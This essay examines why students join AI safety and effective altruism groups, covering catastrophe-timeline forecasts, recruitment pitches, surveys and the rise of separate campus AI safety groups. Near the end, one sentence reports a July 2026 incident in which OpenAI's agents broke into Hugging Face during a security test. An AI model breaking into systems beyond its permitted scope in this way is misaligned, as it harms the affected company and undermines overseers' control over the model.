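The predicted dates range from next year to several centuries away. Samuel Ratnam, the former Atlas fellow who now does alignment research, told 34th Street Magazine about a well-known AI safety scenario in which AI passes a point of no return as early as 2027. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, who said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next ten years. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10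 Years* reports that Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk in March 2026, thinks extinction in less than a decade is more likely than not. Other groups expect much slower change. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in Hirabayashi's 2024 survey thought AI would surpass humans in almost all regards within 30 years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that many members of the Swedish public expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450.

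These dates differ partly because they are for different events, from human-level ability to extinction. *When Will AI Transform Society?* cites a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human occupation by 2116, but gave a much earlier date when asked about tasks instead. Most of the later dates were also given longer ago, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Students in EA and AI safety groups are more likely than other students to hear short estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, because they meet the people who make them. People who expect it to take a century have little reason to run weekend workshops about it. Many members rely on a few well-known forecasters and may not realise how much the estimates vary.

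Students can also confuse a forecast of how likely a disaster is with one of how soon it will come. Hazem Hassan took his 1-in-13 figure from sceptics whose forecasts ran to 2100. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about one percentage point per decade. Yet when Hassan explained why many EA members have poor mental health, he asked the magazine to imagine believing that the world will end in ten years. He may have other reasons to expect a disaster soon, but the sceptics' forecast isn't one of them. That forecast could justify a career in AI safety without giving a student any reason to hurry.

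### From the far future to one's own lifetime

EA's case for AI safety used to start with future generations more often than it does now. In early 2022, two well-known members argued that it should start with people already alive.

Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, reduced the EA pitch to two claims: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought that if either claim was true, most of EA's practical conclusions followed without any moral philosophy. Nanda had recently started work at Anthropic and did not consider himself a longtermist. He complained that introductory courses were full of controversial ideas, such as valuing future people as much as present ones, and that each extra idea gave newcomers another chance to disagree.

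Two months later, Alexander (2022) made a similar argument more bluntly in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about 50 should therefore consider that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought that asking people to care about the year 30,000 first was an inefficient way to tell them this.

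Alexander admitted that longtermism sometimes changes the answer. In his example, one option certainly saves a billion people from poverty, which he assumes is 10% as bad as death. The other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. Both are worth 100 million lives if we count only people alive today, but a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander thought choices this evenly balanced almost never come up.

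Commenters on Nanda's essay raised the more practical objection that a 1% risk is a reason to work on AI only if there is a good plan to lower it, and many people in the field think careless work could raise it. Someone who already works on factory farming can also reply that their problem is important and neglected. Another worry, which Nanda accepted as valid, was that people recruited this way might never learn to compare causes and so miss the next important one.

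William MacAskill disagreed with Alexander about what to promote. He feared that if AI progress slowed down, people who had joined because of a near-term danger might drift away, and those who had warned them would lose credibility. He also feared that people who learned how powerful AI could be, but cared only about the present generation, might want to build it faster for its benefits.

Removing longtermism from the pitch, as Nanda does, makes it depend more on a prediction about when the danger will arrive. The far-future argument works whether that is 2030 or 2130, but Nanda's requires that the danger could arrive fairly soon. That can still mean decades, since a 20-year-old can expect to live for about another 60 years. Three years of study are only 5% of that time, so Nanda's version gives students a reason to consider AI safety but almost no reason to skip their degree.

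The change had reached Stanford by September 2022. Gabriel Mukobi advertised his AI alignment group's seminar in an email that did not mention EA or longtermism, according to the Anchorage Daily News. The email contrasted a world without disease and poverty with human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Six months later, after the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, Mukobi wrote again to warn that safety was not keeping up with rapid progress. Stephen Luby, who taught Stanford's class on human extinction with Paul Edwards, changed the order of his AI lessons to help students see that the risks were imminent. About 100 students completed the alignment group's discussion courses in its first year. This evidence doesn't show whether the new wording helped, because ChatGPT appeared between the two emails.

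### Experiments on the message

Surveys of the general public support part of Nanda's and Alexander's advice. Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024) describes three pilot studies of how much people like different names and descriptions.

| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,400 US adults | Milder and more controversial descriptions of eight causes | People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the difference varied widely between causes. |
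| 2 | About 2,100 US adults | Names, descriptions or both for EA and related ideas | Longtermism did badly in all three forms. Global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well. |
| 3 | About 1,200 UK adults | Specific causes and general movements | AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction came top. Longtermism came last by a wide margin. |

In the third study, the researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose "effective giving" over longtermism if they had to pick one, although effective giving was the second least popular item, after longtermism. People also wanted to learn more about AI safety than about pandemic preparedness. So organisers who drop longtermism and talk about AI directly will probably put off fewer people. Younger respondents liked longtermism somewhat more than older ones, so the advantage could be smaller among students.

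The first study gives a reason not to make the message too frightening. It compared a milder description of AI work, about ensuring safety through research and regulation, with a more controversial one that mentioned human extinction. Neither description included a date, so the study can't show how people react to a deadline. Liking a cause is also very different from planning a career around it.

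Predicting which message will work is hard. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its comparisons, and the bettors got four wrong, including whether British people would prefer AI safety or effective giving. Organisers who are sure that urgency attracts students may be no better at predicting.

Wording may matter less to people who already know the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gave AI experts different short texts on AI safety, and the experts liked some more than others, but none clearly changed their views. The Harvard talk suggests that newcomers are different. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and people who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence. This could matter for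 careers, since students are unlikely to give up a plan because of a risk they feel unsure about. But an hour is little time to form a confident view on this question, and the survey did not ask when the danger would arrive or whether anyone would change their plans.

To test urgency on its own, researchers could vary only whether students hear that they must act now, and count how many in each group apply for AI safety programmes or change their degree over the next few months. If the true rates were 15% and 10%, the study would need about 680 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about as many students as finish introductory courses in the Centre for Effective Altruism's main support programme in two years.

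### Who actually leaves?

The clearest case of students leaving comes from Penn, where by 2024 all the former organisers of the EA club had graduated or taken a leave of absence "to do AI safety", according to 34th Street Magazine. When Hassan arrived and joined the club's online chat, nobody was there. The article doesn't specify how many organisers took leave or where they went.

Short deadlines can weaken the case for recruiting. Hassan says that, by EA's reasoning, leading a club multiplies his impact because he can persuade others to enter AI safety or donate. But a recruit who needs a year to become convinced and three more to finish a degree would have only one year to work before a five-year deadline. An organiser who believes in that deadline may do more good by working on AI directly, as Penn's organisers apparently decided to do.

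Other students have changed what they work on, or are thinking about it, without leaving university. Osgood and Hassan were still at Penn in 2026. Mukobi, who had urged other Stanford students to notice how fast AI was moving, finished his degree in 2023 and went on to a master's in computer science. If most students in EA expected a catastrophe within five years, more of them would probably be leaving. Perhaps they give the short timelines less weight than they seem to in conversation, think a degree will help them enough to be worth the time, or find leaving hard to explain to their parents.

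People who act on a deadline bear the consequences themselves if it turns out to be wrong. Soares still has a retirement account from his time as an engineer at Google, but he hasn't added to it for about ten years. IBTimes UK points out that this shows he means what he says, but not that he is right. A student who leaves university because of someone else's forecast takes a similar risk with less savings and experience to fall back on.

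Warnings from inside the industry became louder in 2026. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He left because he thought both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The Korea Times also reported that more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had called in July for Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling systems more capable than people, although he thought the danger from current models was low.

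A student could draw opposite conclusions from these warnings. If the people building AI are frightened, the work seems more urgent. But Coxon left the industry, and he believes that no company can build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His view favours policy work over a research job at an AI company. A successful slowdown would also give students more time, making it more worthwhile to finish a degree. The main surveys of young people and EA members predate the summer of 2026, so they can't show how students have reacted to these events.

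### Purpose and dread

Urgency appeals to students as well as frightening them. Many of the student leaders whom the Anchorage Daily News described in 2023 saw advanced AI as "the Manhattan Project of their generation". The comparison suggests a small group of talented young people working under time pressure on something that will change history. But it fits the companies racing to develop advanced AI better than the students who want to make it safe, because the Manhattan Project built the bomb.

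Nanda's suggested pitch appeals to ambition too. Before mentioning AI, it tells the stories of Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat probably saved over 250 million lives, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did not report a false warning of a nuclear attack as real. The stories are meant to show students that one person can matter enormously and that the best opportunities often look strange to everyone else. Nanda thinks the risk from AI makes the work worth doing, but he finds it hard to motivate himself with the thought of unlikely disasters. He relies more on intellectual satisfaction and on the company of people in EA, who make AI safety feel "high-status".

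Some students do feel dread. Hassan told 34th Street Magazine that AI risk had made him less happy and less excited about the far future. He said many people in EA have mental health problems, and compared their situation to believing that the whole world has cancer while nobody else notices. This is one student's impression, and anxious people may be more likely to take AI risk seriously, so distress among members wouldn't prove that the ideas caused it.

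Many young people outside EA are anxious about AI as well, as these surveys show.

| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February–March 2026 | 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 | 42% said AI made them anxious, the same as in 2025. The share who felt angry rose by 9 points to 31%, and the share who felt excited fell by 14 points to 22%. |
| Harvard Youth Poll, autumn 2025 | Americans aged 18 to 29 | 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. |
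| Computer science students, published in January 2026 | 28 students | On a scale from 1 to 7, stress about careers because of AI averaged 4.54. |

The Gallup results come from CBS News (2026) and Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). The Harvard Institute of Politics (2025) conducted the poll, and Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America* (2025) reports its figures on jobs. The smallest survey comes from *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also includes interviews. One student worried that even a job working on AI at a large technology company might end in a layoff.

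Much of this anxiety is about work rather than extinction. A student who already fears for their career may be more open to the argument that AI is dangerous, and may welcome a way to do something about it. But Gallup found no rise in anxiety between 2025 and 2026, even though AI improved a great deal, so AI progress doesn't automatically make young people more worried.

Many engineering students also take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), students read a definition of "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe, and rated the importance of considering it when using or developing AI. Of the 862 who answered, 531 (62%) chose 5 or more out of 7. Students from better-off backgrounds tended to give lower ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly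 worried people who had little else to worry about.

### Is it like a religion?

Critics told the Anchorage Daily News that claims about existential risk can sound more like religion than research. 34th Street Magazine reports that the harshest critics see EA as a "secular doomsday cult". EA resembles one in that its members think the world could end, feel a duty to prevent it and try to recruit others. Ratnam says he returned to Non-Trivial, the programme that had convinced him, and tried to "AI safety-pill" its new students. He now lives in a group house for people in the field.

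Members answer that if AI is as dangerous as they think and too few people are working on it, recruiting students is the sensible response. Luby, an epidemiologist rather than a student activist, told the Anchorage Daily News that people don't need to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops on existential risk for students, said on its website that visitors were right to be sceptical. Hassan came to EA partly because he disliked religious arguments and had wanted statistics instead when he was at school in Egypt.

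The members are right that recruiting and strong emotions don't make a belief false. Doctors who expect an epidemic also try to alarm people and recruit volunteers. It matters more whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. At least some do, like the worried forecasters who lowered their estimates once governments and the public took AI risk more seriously.

Dates make claims of urgency easier to check, but only if members say in advance what would count against those claims. Hassan hopes for a "self-defeating prophecy", in which AI safety work succeeds and everyone later accuses its supporters of exaggerating. The hope is generous, but a peaceful 2036 would then fit his beliefs as well as a disaster would. A student about to give up a degree could ask whoever is urging them to hurry what that person expects to see in the next year or two, and what they would conclude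 if it didn't happen.

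## Does the attraction persist where AI safety is offered without effective altruism?

The attraction mostly persists without effective altruism (EA). Since 2022, separate AI safety groups have recruited students without teaching them EA first, and at several universities they attracted far more applicants than the EA group did. So students don't need EA's philosophy or its introductory course to become interested in AI safety. It is harder to tell whether these groups would have existed without EA, because people from EA started many of them and EA's main funder paid for much of their work. Applying for an AI course also doesn't mean a student considers AI the world's most pressing problem.

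### How Stanford's group split off

Stanford's EA organisers noticed that AI attracted people who weren't drawn to EA. During the 2021–22 academic year, they invited more AI speakers to their Monday dinners, and emails about those speakers brought in many students they had never met. Some of these students knew about the introductory EA course but had decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt that the group had no room for causes other than AI.

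In spring 2022 the organisers decided to move most of the AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. In *The Tree of Life*, his plan for the group, Mukobi argued that people can work on AI alignment without "an EA mindset", and that some students who would be good at it might find EA off-putting. He wanted to reach them through university-wide email lists, professors' classes, and clubs for policy and entrepreneurship.

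In his draft invitation, he told students that AI could transform the world within their lifetimes, that the result would probably be bad by default, and that the field needed talented people like them. Everyone who came would get free food and books. During the hour, the organisers would show a short introductory talk, lead a discussion and ask people to sign up for a reading group. Students who finished the reading group and seemed promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and help finding a job.

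Mukobi's plan left EA out of the invitation but kept many of the other influences that might draw students in, including a frightening prediction, free food and a close community. Stanford's experience therefore tests whether students need EA's moral philosophy, but not whether the arguments alone would attract them. Mukobi still wanted members with a decent level of altruism and concern for safety, because people without these might use their new skills to make AI more powerful. In June 2023 he added a note that the group had diverged significantly from parts of the plan, so the plan is better evidence of what the founders intended than of what every student experienced.

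### Harvard and MIT before ChatGPT

The best evidence that students were interested in AI safety before ChatGPT comes from Harvard and MIT. In autumn 2022, a group of about 15 students who met weekly to read AI papers grew into two large organisations. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by the organisers, reports that more than 230 people applied for their introductory course. About 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term. The participants included undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

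The organisers had recruited these people before ChatGPT came out and FTX collapsed, both in November, so neither event can explain the 230 applications, although AI was already visibly improving. There is also no clear sign of a rush afterwards. In spring 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its fellowship. That is fewer than the 130 who had enrolled in the autumn, although the spring figure may leave out MIT's course.

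The organisers presented AI safety mainly as interesting technical problems that also happened to be extremely important. They advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. Many participants said their favourite topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The topic came up only in weeks seven and eight, after many people had dropped out, so the organisers planned to introduce technical material earlier.

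Some of the attraction was therefore probably to AI as a subject rather than to preventing a catastrophe. Friendship may also have mattered. More people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard, and the organisers suggested this might be partly because fewer groups of friends had joined together at MIT. So AI safety groups can involve social influence even when nobody mentions EA.

The courses also had unusually generous support, and an EA course with as much support might have grown too. Harvard's team had its own office, and the organisers served food and printed the readings for participants to read during the sessions. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on the topic they taught. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the two groups' activities, or about an hour a week for each student enrolled in the introductory course.

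### Do students need to care about the far future?

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who wrote *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* and reported the fivefold difference in applications at MIT, previously ran Stanford's EA group. In his experience, a large share, and perhaps most, of the people who work full-time on existential risk from AI aren't motivated mainly by impartial concern for everyone, including future generations.

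A commenter asked what, besides fear for themselves or their families, could motivate students who come to AI safety without effective altruism. Jeyapragasan's essay mentions alarm about AI and amazement at how fast it is improving. But he worried that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than he expected. He also thought many of the people likely to have the most impact would have come to AI through effective altruism rather than by first joining an AI safety group. His evidence is his own impression of people who already work in the field, and he was promoting the kind of group he had helped to run.

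His view is compatible with the EA Survey finding that people who accept longtermism give AI a higher priority. EA members are comparing AI with causes such as malaria and factory farming, and the number of future people can make a big difference to that comparison. A computing student who already plans to work on AI may only be choosing between making it more powerful and making it safer, and can prefer safety without having any opinion about the distant future.

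Another commenter pointed out that recruitment numbers are an incomplete measure, because many people who join EA stay for years and devote much of their lives to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an EA course gets 20 applicants and an AI safety course gets 100. If 25% of the EA applicants and 5% of the others end up working to reduce the risks of AI, each course adds five people to the field, even though the AI safety course had five times as many applicants.

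Nobody seems to have followed both kinds of applicant for long enough to compare them. The Harvard and MIT organisers report that 85 people in total attended two retreats, and that several at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue AI alignment or a related career. Those statements are stronger evidence of interest than an application, but people often feel most committed at the end of an inspiring weekend.

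### Separate in name, less so in practice

An AI safety group that never mentions EA may still introduce its members to EA's ideas. According to the Anchorage Daily News, students in these reading groups received free copies of books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which Harvard's EA group also read. Stanford AI Alignment gave away Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an essential book in EA circles, until an old racist message by Bostrom surfaced in January 2023. People from EA did much of the organising and wrote much of the reading, so Jeyapragasan expected some students who met them to come to sympathise with their ideas.

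The groups also shared people and money. Guests at the Harvard and MIT retreats came from AI companies and research organisations, as well as from Open Philanthropy and the Global Challenges Project. By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy's organiser fellowship was paying many of the students who led AI safety clubs.

These links have continued. The EA Forum's directory of groups includes MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), and the movement's main website advertises the *Pathfinder Fellowship* for AI safety organisers partly as a route to greater "engagement with EA". MAIA also runs weekend retreats with Harvard's group every semester. In April 2025, members of CAIAC, Columbia's AI safety club, attended one of their workshops with students from Boston University and Georgia Tech. The speakers included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

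A student can skip EA's philosophy course and still read the same books, meet the same people and apply to the same funder as EA students. If deference or money explains some of the interest in AI safety among EA students, it could also explain some of the interest among students in AI safety groups. Comparing the two groups gives the strongest evidence against the idea that students must work through EA's sequence of charity comparisons, animal welfare and longtermism before they are drawn to AI safety.

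Technical interest seems to be a better explanation for the fivefold difference at MIT than free food, which EA groups also offer. To a typical computing student, a course on AI safety sounds like a chance to learn how modern AI works, while "effective altruism" doesn't suggest anything about computers. In the discussion of Jeyapragasan's essay, one commenter similarly wrote that university AI safety groups mostly attract students who are already interested in AI. Organisers could test how much the label matters by advertising the same course as AI safety to some randomly chosen students and as EA to others.

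### How many groups are there now?

The five counts in the table give only a rough idea of the growth, because no count used the same method for the whole period. The two from 2022 come from one organiser's informal list.

| When | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 16 | Student groups with substantial AI safety activities, most of them EA clubs |
| November 2022 | About 30 | The same kinds of group |
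| Mid-2023 | About 20 | American and European campuses with AI safety groups |
| Autumn 2025 | 51 | Universities in 11 countries with organisers in the Pathfinder Fellowship |
| July 2026 | 37 | AI safety groups among the top 100 American universities |

The autumn 2025 figure comes from Kairos, which had 65 organisers in that round. Astral Codex Ten's list for autumn 2026 includes EA meetups at 79 universities. Both lists leave out some groups, but AI safety groups are no longer a minor offshoot of EA on campus.

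AI safety university groups still depend on a few determined students. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced a Kairos-funded project to find students who could start groups at universities without one. They write that a founder usually has to learn about AI safety without a local group, find out that support exists, and be willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. So students may be interested in AI safety even where there is no group, and an existing group may mostly reflect one unusually keen student.

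Groups can also disappear. The Anchorage Daily News named New York University among campuses with an AI safety group in 2023, but it is on Chin and Rodskog's 2026 list of universities without one. The list may have missed some groups, though, since it also includes Vanderbilt, where one of the four undergraduates offering to run AI safety events in 2026 had founded a group.

Funding has helped the recent growth. In September, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving for all its programmes, not only student groups. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100. The *Pathfinder Fellowship* quotes one organiser who believes their group wouldn't exist without the programme, although programmes tend to choose favourable quotes for their websites.

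Outside events seem to have increased interest too. Kairos's part-time research programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, compared with 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The applicants include professionals as well as students, and Kairos says many of the additional applications were of lower quality. But the surge suggests that news about AI can now partly replace EA courses as a way of getting people interested in AI safety.

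Kairos also counted about 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes, and it thinks it was the main influence on many of them. It doesn't say how many of the 80 were undergraduates or how many had already been involved in EA.

### What happened to the EA groups?

AI safety can also draw students out of EA groups. The clearest example is Penn's EA club, which 34th Street Magazine describes as empty by 2024. The organisers who took leave to work on AI safety don't seem to have left an AI safety group behind, since Penn is on Chin and Rodskog's list. Interest in AI safety may have emptied Penn's EA club without giving other students a new place to learn about AI.

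Jessica McCurdy, who worked on EA groups for years, was also drawn to AI safety. *Rekindling the Fire* (McCurdy, 2024) describes how the collapse of FTX and rapid progress in AI made her question whether to stay in EA. AI safety groups were doing very well, while EA had begun to feel "a bit low-status". She spent much of the following year setting up an organisation to support AI safety groups, then decided that she belonged in EA.

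Wider figures show some decline in EA after 2022, but not a collapse. A Dutch organiser estimated in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* that about 291 people completed introductory courses at Dutch university groups in 2022 and 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. However, 2022 was an exceptional year. Completions across the Netherlands, including national and online courses, rose from 45 in 2021 to 402 in 2022, then fell to 298 in 2023 and 190 in 2024, which is still about four times the 2021 total.

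Internationally, engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025, according to the Centre's *Building Sustainable Momentum*. Joris P. reports that at the university groups that received extra help from the Centre, applications for introductory courses rose from an average of 14 in autumn 2023 to 32 in autumn 2024. The extra mentoring and planning may explain that rise more than students' interest in EA does.

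These figures don't show where the missing students went. FTX may have put some of them off, although Jeyapragasan found that the scandal affected students at top universities much less than he had expected. He cites a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX. Others may have joined an AI safety group instead, or had less time. EA recovered in 2025 while AI safety groups were still expanding, so both can grow at once. The groups are more likely to compete for organisers, because a campus may have only a handful of students willing to run either one.

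That competition may get worse as students leave sooner. Kairos used to think that its best participants needed one to three years to start contributing to AI safety, but now estimates five to nine months. It says many more people are making risky moves, such as dropping out of university to work on AI. This helps organisations that want to hire soon, but students who leave early aren't there to run the group in later years.

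### Should the two kinds of group separate?

Stanford's organisers wanted to separate the groups partly for EA's sake. If most AI events were held elsewhere, the EA group could return to comparing causes, and members who cared about other problems might feel more welcome. Jeyapragasan mainly wanted to help AI safety. In his experience, graduate students and professors were more willing to take part in groups with a clear technical subject. He also thought spending on offices, workshops and organisers' pay looked stranger when a group did it in the name of altruism.

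McCurdy collected the arguments for caution in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, a 2023 companion to Jeyapragasan's essay. The successful AI safety groups were then only about a year old. They were at top universities and had talented organisers and a lot of support, so their results might not last or be repeated elsewhere. EA groups had a longer record and also produced people who worked on AI safety. An organiser who would run an excellent EA group but a mediocre AI safety group might therefore help AI safety more by staying with EA.

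She also worried that AI safety groups could replace EA groups entirely. Universities used to have separate groups devoted to 80,000 Hours and to Giving What We Can, but EA groups replaced almost all of them. If AI safety groups did the same to EA groups, students would have fewer places to ask which problem deserves their attention. That would matter even to someone who thinks the best answer today is AI, because another problem could become more important.

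A group devoted to AI safety has less reason than an EA group to ask whether AI is the right priority. McCurdy thought EA courses did more to encourage careful thinking, though she didn't think they were especially good at it. Jeyapragasan admitted that the AI safety groups he knew had emphasised truth-seeking less, and that emphasising it felt slightly unnatural there. Both organisers also saw a risk that the groups would lead some students to make AI more powerful.

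By 2024, McCurdy thought people had moved too far towards AI safety groups. She cited an Open Philanthropy survey of people in careers the funder considered especially valuable. Respondents named up to four important influences, most often university groups, many of which were EA groups. Eli Rose, who led the funder's work on bringing people into these fields, told her he had been surprised by how often EA and related ideas were the main influence on people's careers.

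This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence of which kind of group works better now. Most people with established careers in 2024 were students when few AI safety groups existed, so not many could have credited such a group instead of EA. McCurdy also had a reason to be optimistic, since her talk encouraged people to work on EA groups and the Centre was hiring.

Some people in EA also want AI safety to stay connected to EA because they expect advanced AI to raise new moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights. They think people trained only in technical research will be less prepared to answer these questions. Others reply that AI safety now has clearer plans and more jobs, so newcomers can contribute without first studying a general theory of how to do good.

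Jeyapragasan and McCurdy both wanted to keep some EA groups and some AI safety groups. In 2023, McCurdy's rough hope for the next year or two was that the 5 to 15 best universities for AI would have strong AI safety groups, alongside EA groups that focused on comparing causes. AI safety groups have since spread well beyond those universities, and Chin and Rodskog are now looking for founders at small colleges such as Carleton, Grinnell and Spelman. These colleges don't have the computer science PhD students who could lead discussions at Harvard and MIT. If groups there also fill their courses, that will be some evidence that the enthusiasm at MIT isn't limited to a few highly technical universities.
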